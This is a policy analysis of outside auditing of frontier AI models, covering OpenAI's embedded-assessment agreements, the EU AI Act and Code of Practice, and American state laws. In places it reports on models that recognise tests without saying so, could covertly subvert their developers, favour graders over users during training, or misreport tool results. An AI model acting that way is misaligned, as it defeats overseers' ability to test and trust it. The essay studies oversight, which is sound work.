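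They set five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, control their own reports and have no other significant business with the company. Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be able to speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence, with only time-limited redactions to protect critical interests such as security and privacy. Companies should not be able to punish an evaluator for an unflattering result. Finally, evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive customer data.

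The last condition would require a company to share its methods with evaluators but not to have good ones, so its effect would differ between companies. At Anthropic, where researchers suppressed evaluation awareness by changing activations, an evaluator doing comparable work would get the same tools. At a company whose own safety staff only read transcripts, an evaluator would get only transcripts.

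On September 21, Charnock and several co-authors published GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They recommend starting assessments immediately on at least three subjects: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Assessments should run continuously, and evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every three months. They also think embedding can combine deeper access with stronger security, which seems right for the weights.

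OpenAI was more specific about its own plans the next day. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company would let outsiders assess models during training, though it named no partner and set no access terms. OpenAI also published four areas for assessment and seven principles. One area, Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception.

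OpenAI wanted assessors of its safeguards against misuse to have grey-box access. Developers would get time to fix a problem before publication and could request redactions. Delaying publication makes sense when assessors find a way past the safeguards, since others could copy it, but less sense when they find that the company broke its own rules.

### The agreements at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, were already testing OpenAI's models. The other two are Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire, the interpretability start-up that built Rakuten's probes. OpenAI presented the programme as carrying out its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026) finds that plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but points out that the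 company didn't mention Altman's pledge.

| Organisation | What it examines | Listed access | Activations | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Not listed | The public, in two reports |
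| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records | Not listed | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning, selected tests, old transcripts and safety case documents | Not listed | The public, for released models only; a board committee gets the full report |
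| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's platform | Yes | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Training checkpoints are the most useful addition to the final model. An auditor with only the final model can measure how often it misbehaves but can't tell when the behaviour appeared. If a model cheated in 1 per cent of tasks at one checkpoint and 5 per cent at the next, the auditor could search the training in between for the cause. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes related work it had done earlier with OpenAI, which found that models could increasingly favour what a grader wanted over what the user had asked for as reinforcement learning went on.

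However, checkpoint access doesn't necessarily include access to activations. METR may sample from the checkpoints, which requires only queries and wouldn't let it compare their activations the way Minder and colleagues did for fine-tuned models.

Apollo Research will test four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's lack of access to activations matters most for the fourth claim. Its researchers can change a prompt and, if the model's behaviour changes, check whether its written reasoning mentions the change. But they can't check directly for reasoning the model doesn't write down, which is where most of the clear signs of evaluation awareness appeared in Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview.

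OpenAI says Goodfire's researchers will analyse internals mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment, and that its own researchers will use the findings to make safety improvements. Of the four, Goodfire is the most likely to produce an interpretability finding that someone acts on, because OpenAI's researchers can change the training. It is also the least like an auditor, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests some independence but also a close relationship.

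### Money, publication and disputes

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and a temporary workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR also refuses payment for its risk assessments. In 2025, OpenAI said that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that the compensation never depended on the result, and that some assessors turned it down.

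An auditor that refuses a fee avoids financial pressure but still depends on the developer for access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. OpenAI could offer less access for it if it disliked the first report.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and may ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model often deceived its supervisors, the public would not learn of this unless the model was released or a released model did the same. Apollo Research considers internal use one of the most dangerous stages, so this restriction withholds findings that the public may need most.

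The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can raise disagreements about access or redactions with OpenAI's executives and with the committee, which it can approach directly. This is a real safeguard if the committee's members are willing to overrule the company's managers.

Apollo Research's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research is also limited in what it can publish from conversations with staff. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo Research could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or if its own team could establish it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo Research could report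 the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what had been left out.

Transluce's terms meet some of the Forum's conditions and clearly miss others:

| Condition | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Independence and control of the report | No payment, and control of the report; OpenAI approves which staff take part |
| Several organisations | Four, with different subjects |
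| Redactions only for critical interests | OpenAI may ask to remove any non-public information |
| Public release of findings | Not for internal-only models |
| Direct contact with the board's oversight body | Yes |
| Protection against retaliation | No fee to withhold, but OpenAI controls future access |
| Access equal to that of privileged employees | No; Transluce says so itself |

If OpenAI turns down a request for more access, Transluce will report what it asked for and how the refusal affected its conclusions. These disclosures are useful even when an assessment finds no deception, because they help readers judge whether Transluce had enough access to detect it.

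### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic has made its own arrangements with METR, the consulting firm Accenture and others. METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows what outsiders can contribute. It raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without people and led some to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

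An auditor assessing a company's internal use of AI wants records of how staff use AI and how quickly projects advance, rather than a model's activations. Employee-level access and white-box access overlap only partly. A company could give auditors all the access that employees in comparable jobs have and still leave interpretability to its own researchers, if those employees do no interpretability work.

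### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research's assessors may talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

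Von Arx added that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee doing the same work could search old discussions of a failed test or ask a colleague on another team about it. An assessor who can only request particular records has to know that they exist. Full access would expose personal and legal matters unrelated to safety, but this would justify excluding only some channels.

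Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees in the autumn, and the three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. Korbak thinks embedded auditing works only if auditors really have an employee's access, and fails if the company hires them "to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". His dismissal may have biased him, but Transluce's own statement about its access supports his main point.

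In response, OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most.

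The point about standards is only partly convincing. The Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Transluce will document its working conditions using the Forum's existing standard, AEF-1. But both are evaluators' proposals that the companies haven't agreed to. Starting with a small trial is sensible when outsiders are about to see unreleased models, but Altman's pledge didn't mention a trial, and OpenAI hasn't said when employee-level access will follow.

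Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and chose credible partners, but concludes that it does not meet the commitment. That seems fair. Since November 2025, OpenAI's auditors have gained training records, several checkpoints, a way to appeal to the board and more freedom to publish, but they still get very little compared with an employee on OpenAI's safety team.

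### The dispute with Apollo Research

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo Research and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" the company intended to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.

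The two men may be describing different things. OpenAI had planned the assessment in two stages, and Chen's phrase allows for more access later, whereas Meinke understood the limit to apply to the whole assessment. But even for the first stage, OpenAI's announcement had promised selected models and checkpoints, in the plural, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Nightingale's researchers wrote in a memo that the access offered was less than this and not enough to assess the claims.

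They are probably right if the limit stands. Apollo Research might find out whether one part of one model's training rewarded subversion, but it could say nothing about the rest of the training and would have hardly any evidence on whether models had attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo Research had earlier warned that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

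The talks were ongoing as of December 5. OpenAI grants the access voluntarily, so it can settle them as it likes. Apollo Research can embarrass OpenAI by publicly describing a refusal, or it can decline to give an assessment, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6.

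## What laws, codes and proposed standards require

Under rules in force since August 2026, the European Commission may order a developer to let it inspect and change a model's internal state. Outside auditors, by contrast, have to negotiate with OpenAI for access. California, New York and Illinois also regulate the largest developers, but none of their laws expressly entitles an auditor to a model's weights or activations.

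### What downstream companies can ask for in Europe

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it for companies that plan to build it into their own AI systems. The documents must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. They must also describe its architecture and include information about its training data, though the developer can still protect trade secrets. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models.

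The bank's vendor could therefore ask what kind of data went into the base model, but couldn't ask for the model's activations. The bank has the same right only if it counts as a provider as well as a deployer. Article 53 doesn't mention interpretability findings. Still, a tendency to give poorer customers worse advice is a limitation of the model, so the vendor could reasonably argue that a developer who knows of it has to disclose it.

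A fine-tuner can also become a provider of the model, with its own duty to document what it changed. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. When a company fine-tunes all of a model's weights, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a vendor would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to become a provider, while a million banking conversations of a thousand tokens each come to only 1 billion.

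Almost every fine-tuner will stay below the threshold, which measures the amount of computing used and not how much the model's behaviour changes. Even a vendor that turns a well-behaved model malicious by training it on a few thousand wrong answers will stay below it.

### The Commission's power to inspect a model

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents under Article 91. Developers that give incomplete or misleading answers face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

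Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if a developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Its request for access must give reasons and a deadline.

Article 92 mentions APIs and source code, but not weights or activations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, allows access to include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". A language model's state as it runs consists largely of activations, so the Commission's experts could use probes and steering. They could also get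 every level of access that the developer's employees have, as Altman promised outside evaluators in September. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's tests, so that the developer can't train the next version to pass them.

Only the Commission can request this access, not the bank's auditor, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The vendor could complain to the AI Office that the developer had broken the Act, but biased loan advice probably isn't a breach on its own, because a developer's duties mainly concern documentation, copyright and systemic risk. The vendor would do better to argue that the developer had concealed a known limitation.

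After a bad finding, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use these powers.

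### In-house and outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable models can show they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers how they assess systemic risks. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The Code has separate rules for a developer's own evaluation teams (Appendix 3.4), outside evaluators before release (Appendix 3.5) and outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5).

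| | In-house team | Outside evaluator before release | Outside evaluator after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Activations, gradients, logits, chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, "as appropriate" | Adequate access under the same rules as the in-house team | The most capable released version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | Relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate | Adequate information under the same rules | Not specified |
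| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | The same norm | Not specified |
| When the developer is exempt | No exemption listed in the appendix | The model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | The model is similar to or safer than one already assessed |
| Main conditions | Security measures suited to the access | Security protocols, confidentiality and, for access to unreleased weights, background checks | Published selection criteria and rules for disclosing findings |

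On paper, outside evaluators can claim the same pre-release access as the developer's own staff. The Future of Life Institute interprets the Code this way in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which lists activations, gradients and logits among what outsiders should receive. Charnock and colleagues interpret it more cautiously and think black-box access may meet its minimum requirement.

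The disagreement is over what "appropriate" means. The Code lets a company meet that standard through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues put white-box access in the "more innovative" group because no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model. This reading is plausible but somewhat circular, because if what companies usually offer determines what they are required to offer, they can keep the minimum low by all offering little.

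The Code's wording matters mainly to outside evaluators, because a developer's own team already has access to the model's activations. If the developer says that queries are enough, an outside evaluator who disagrees can't compel it to provide more and can only hope that the AI Office takes up the matter.

The exemption for developers that can't find an evaluator could also weaken the rule. To use it, a developer has to search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and then count the lack of an outside evaluation as added uncertainty. But good evaluators may turn down a job because the access offered is too limited to support a conclusion. The Code requires adequate access, so a developer shouldn't benefit from those refusals. The AI Office would have to check why the search failed.

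Twenty business days is much longer than the three working days the UK AI Security Institute had to test Opus 4.6. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer may change the model during a longer test, so evaluators end up testing something rather different from the product.

After a model's release, evaluators are no longer entitled to its activations, but they gain some protection. Developers must give them free access and may not retaliate against them for publishing findings, provided the evaluators follow the disclosure rules. A developer can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections cover models on the market, so they wouldn't help Transluce publish a finding about a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

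A bad finding doesn't automatically stop a release, because the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define in advance which risks it will accept, and leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out what a model can do. If it judges a risk unacceptable, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. It must justify its judgement to the AI Office in a report that is normally unredacted. The report includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and describes what access each evaluation team had. The AI Office would therefore learn if the in-house team used activations to study evaluation awareness while the outside team could only read transcripts, and it could send in its own experts under Article 92.

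### Three American state laws

California and New York both came close to requiring audits by law. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow first, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original RAISE Act also required an annual audit, but legislators dropped the requirement when they amended the act in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly kept the requirement in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

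All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on the text of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, and the Illinois act. The penalties listed for Illinois come from Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
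|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Mostly takes effect January 1, 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| What an outside auditor can demand | Nothing | Nothing | "All materials reasonably necessary" for the audit |
| What the developer publishes | A safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and how far outside evaluators took part | The same | The same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted report |
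| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The law imposes no new duties on the bank and its vendor, but it also gives them no right to information beyond what the developer publishes.

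In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the act on frameworks and transparency reports. The word "materials" in the act most naturally means documents and records, and this part of the act doesn't mention activations or a right to run tests. An auditor could argue for more if, for example, the developer had promised in its framework to check for evaluation awareness by steering the model. The auditor would then need to see the results of those experiments and might need to repeat some of them. If the developer had promised only to read transcripts, the auditor would have little basis for requesting activations.

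A developer could therefore pass the audit by following a weak framework. A New York bill introduced in May 2026 would have the state's regulators set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 (New York State Senate, 2026).

Frameworks can also help auditors, because all three laws require large developers to follow their own. If a developer's framework promised to give outside evaluators activations, the developer would risk a penalty for withholding them. It could still remove the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Even so, the promise would be much firmer than Altman's public pledge.

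If an audit in Illinois finds material deviations from the act, the auditor describes them and recommends improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The attorney general can then seek a penalty, but the audit rules don't let the auditor or the state block a release. A first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue, so embarrassment and pressure from customers will probably matter more.

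California and New York rely on developers to describe their own conduct accurately. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without independent verification, California may be able to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its point is sound, because an attorney general who reads only a published summary can't easily tell whether a developer skipped a test.

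A federal law could eventually replace some of these rules. Illinois will let developers comply by meeting a federal standard, but only if that standard includes equivalent audits. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported in July that two members of Congress, one from each party, had released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The firm listed the draft among proposals for independent audits.

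### Access levels for one audit question

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to give words like "appropriate" a definite meaning. Each level combines model access, information and time. AL1 is for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for very large jumps or cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation. The table applies the levels to an auditor checking whether a model recognises tests without stating this in its output.

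| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | Information from the developer | Time | What the auditor could learn about hidden evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, with checkpoints, the chain of thought, a version without refusal training, and filters off | Outlines of training data and internal tests; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | How often the model writes that it suspects a test |
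| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on custom data, see token probabilities and filter results, and change how it samples tokens | Also a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | How close the model came to writing its suspicion when it didn't |
| AL3 | Also read and change activations, compute gradients and choose the training objective | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Whether activations indicate a suspicion, and whether suppressing it changes behaviour |

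In most of the cases where Anthropic found clear signs that Mythos Preview had a suspicion, the model wrote nothing about it. An auditor at AL1 reading the chain of thought would have missed those cases.

With AL2, the auditor could stop the model partway through its reasoning and read the probability that it would continue with "This looks like a test", which is far quicker than sampling thousands of continuations. But a model that has learned not to mention its suspicions may give those words a low probability even when it has recognised the test. The auditor could also fine-tune the model to report suspicions, using conversations that are obviously tests or obviously real, and then try it on harder ones. However, the model might only learn to classify conversations when asked, which wouldn't reveal what it had recognised during the original test.

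Only AL3 lets the auditor look in the activations for the model's suspicion that it is being tested, then suppress that suspicion to see whether the model behaves worse. Even this may not show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, since Anthropic's suppression experiments didn't fully remove the suspicion.

The access levels mention viewing a model's chain of thought but not editing it. Apollo Research changed o3's behaviour by editing its written reasoning. Adding the ability to edit to AL1 or AL2 would let auditors repeat that experiment on other models.

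The levels also make it harder to request only limited access to activations. Charnock and colleagues class such access as grey-box in their general scheme but leave it out of their list for AL2. An auditor who wanted scores from a probe on one layer would have to ask for AL3, which includes gradients and custom training they didn't need, and a developer could easily refuse such a broad request.

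Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels. An auditor might combine AL1's model access with AL3's information and read the developer's own reports on unspoken awareness. For Mythos Preview, those would presumably include the verbaliser results and the suppression experiments. Reading the reports would take far less effort than repeating the work, but the auditor would have to trust that the developer had done it well, and many developers may not have done it at all.

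Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now. Their classification of AL3 may already need updating because OpenAI has given Goodfire access to model internals. However, Goodfire works more like a contractor than an auditor.

### How far to trust an audit

Even an auditor with complete access can reach a wrong conclusion if the developer supplies a better-behaved model than the one customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which rate how much confidence an audit justifies. AVERI led the work, whose more than 40 authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

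AAL-1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

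These levels would help readers judge an audit of evaluation awareness. If an auditor with white-box access reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested barely changed its behaviour, but took the developer's word that this was the released version, the finding deserves less confidence than its technical detail suggests. Although access to activations can reveal deception by a model, it does little to reveal deception by a company, which auditors need records, interviews and some way to check which model they received to detect.

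Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change. For example, a finding about evaluation awareness might expire when the developer retrains the model. Illinois's yearly audits could easily miss several models released between one audit and the next.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard (2025), which Transluce is using to document its conditions at OpenAI, sets minimum working conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess the subject of the evaluation. It also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and known weaknesses, where relevant. Tying access to the subject makes sense, because a test for biased loan advice doesn't need gradients, but a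 developer and an evaluator may disagree about what access is sufficient.

AEF-1 recommends giving auditors fine-tuning access where a model's users can fine-tune it. That protects against harm that customers might cause, but auditors have a weaker claim to access when a developer closes its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing. They might still want to fine-tune the model to bring out hidden behaviour.

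### Objections to wider access

Developers have good reason to worry about the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters will learn how to defeat them, and that this knowledge could leak. A malicious evaluator could also use a version without refusal training to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the weights on their own servers, issue temporary accounts, and give each person only the access they need. The Code also tells developers to consider these risks and protect against them, but doesn't treat them as a general excuse for refusing deeper access.

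The danger doesn't rise steadily with the access level (AL). For a model like Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, a version without refusals may be the most dangerous thing to hand over, and it falls under AL1. A probe score for evaluation awareness requires AL3 but would be useless to an attacker. Developers worried about misuse should therefore find some requests for internals easier to grant than requests they already accept.

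Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators who work with several companies can't forget what they have learned. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. They suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team. This protects secrets during the audit, but the public still has to rely on a redacted report. Illinois makes developers describe and justify their redactions, but DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. Brundage and colleagues would send full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. This seems better than the Illinois arrangement, because someone outside the company could check whether the redactions had removed an embarrassing finding.

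Evaluations take up developers' staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would shorten negotiations and that one dedicated contact could handle most requests. They add that token probabilities would let evaluators get reliable results from fewer samples. These changes would help only modestly, and they wouldn't increase the number of auditors. Illinois has allowed roughly a year and a half to build up auditing expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Apollo Research plans to use six people for four months at OpenAI alone, so it will be hard to find enough people for annual audits of every large developer, particularly people who can work with activations.

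An auditor may also be too close to the developer it audits. Illinois forbids the two from having a financial interest in each other and bars payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also propose a non-profit overseer, with government-approved standards, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

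The Commission avoids much of this problem by choosing its own experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the few organisations with experience of this work, but all three have agreements with OpenAI that the Commission would have to weigh. Under the regulation, such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. That is sensible, because a strict ban would leave the Commission choosing mostly among people who had never examined the internals of a leading closed model.

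## Getting a finding to someone who can act on it

A finding about a model's internals improves safety only if someone sees the fault, someone checks that it is real, and someone has the ability, the authority and a reason to change the model or its use. Wider access helps people see and check faults, but does much less to get companies to fix them.

### Where findings get lost

The fault may go unnoticed. The developer may not be looking for bad loan advice, and the bank, which sees only text, would have to think of sending paired messages to find it.

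People can't check a finding if they can't agree on what the evidence shows. When Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's answer as 491, features for deception suggested one cause and circuit tracing suggested a more innocent one. Someone who received only the feature labels could not have chosen between the two explanations. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. Showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent is even harder, and Orgad and colleagues call this problem largely unsolved even for models with public weights.

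The party that knows about a fault may be unable to correct it, like a vendor that loses access to fine-tuning. It may also lack an incentive to act. A developer has little reason to retrain a model for one bank, and a vendor that reports a fault to the bank could lose the contract.

These losses compound. If 80 per cent of faults get through each of the four stages, companies fix 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of them. If only 20 per cent get through the last stage, because companies have little reason to act, the total falls to 10 per cent. Even if every fault were then seen, companies would fix only 13 per cent.

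The last stage does look weak in practice. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. For 154 (86 per cent) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly attributed any specific, proportionate response to the finding. The true rate of inaction is probably lower, because companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so.

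That leaves 25 findings with a documented response. If auditors produced twice as many findings and companies responded at the same rate, there would be 50. If companies responded to half of all existing findings, there would be about 90.

### A developer finds a fault in its own model

Suppose the developer of the bank's base model finds an SAE feature for financial hardship, and finds that the model tends to leave out the cheapest loan when this feature is active. The bank's vendor has fine-tuned the model through a cloud host.

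| Who learns of it | What they learn | Channel | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's interpretability researchers | The feature and the bad advice occur together | SAE results on test conversations | Suppress the feature to see whether the advice improves; write paired test messages |
| The developer's training and product teams | The fault is real, and how often it appears | Internal report | Correct the data, retrain, delay the next version, or accept the fault |
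| The cloud host | A corrected version exists | Notice from the developer | Offer the new version and alert customers who use the old one |
| The vendor | The base model has a known limitation | System card, release notes, or the documents that Article 53 of the AI Act requires | Test its own version, change the instructions, or fine-tune the corrected model |
| The bank | Its assistant may give poorer customers worse advice | Email from the vendor | Run paired messages, refer loan questions to staff, or withdraw the assistant |
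| The bank's auditor | The fault and the bank's response | The bank's records | Retest with messages that nobody else has seen, and report to the bank |
| The bank's customers | Probably nothing | A notice or news story, if there is one | Complain, or ask a member of staff |

The developer could easily fail to pass the finding on. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, by Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), applies a principle from financial reporting, that companies should disclose whatever could reasonably influence the reader's decisions. What to disclose therefore depends on who the reader is. A safety researcher reading a system card for evidence about cyberattacks may not care about loan advice, but the vendor would. The wording also matters. The vendor can do little with "a feature for financial hardship affects recommendations", but it can start testing the same day if it is told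 that "the model may omit the cheapest loan when a customer sounds worried" and given twenty test messages.

Correcting the base model doesn't correct the bank's assistant. The vendor built its version by fine-tuning the old weights, so customers keep getting the old advice until the vendor fine-tunes the new base model and the bank accepts the result. Fine-tuning may have weakened the fault or made it worse, but the developer can't check because the host keeps the vendor's version in accounts the developer can't access.

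*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to share evaluation findings without revealing trade secrets. When an evaluation draws on evidence from both a developer and a deployer, each would receive the findings about its own system. For example, a bank would learn when its assistant gives bad advice, and the developer would learn which feature of the model to examine. The evaluator would also state what evidence would show that a serious problem had been fixed, then retest and check that the fix had not caused new faults. Unresolved problems would stay on the record.

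If the developer has no duty to share information, the bank's auditor could be left without what it needs. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data, which hindered later audits. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to give information to those who evaluate deployed systems, much as Article 53 requires them to give it to companies that build on their models.

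### An academic finds a fault in an open-weight model

Suppose a university researcher downloads an open-weight model and finds a direction in its activations that corresponds to financial distress. Deleting the direction makes the model's loan advice to richer and poorer customers much more alike. (Orgad and colleagues cite similar work in medicine, where swapping activations may reveal that a model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic group.) The researcher publishes the direction, the code and the test messages.

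This route is clearly better than the first for checking a finding. Other researchers can repeat the experiment within days without the developer's permission, and the developer can't give them a better-behaved model.

Telling the right people is harder. A researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* said he writes a paper and puts it online, and that it is unclear whom to tell when a flaw in a model also affects every company that builds on it. An academic can email the developer and post a warning where people download the weights, but has no list of the vendors that use the model. Even the supply chain map by Cen and colleagues leaves out private deals.

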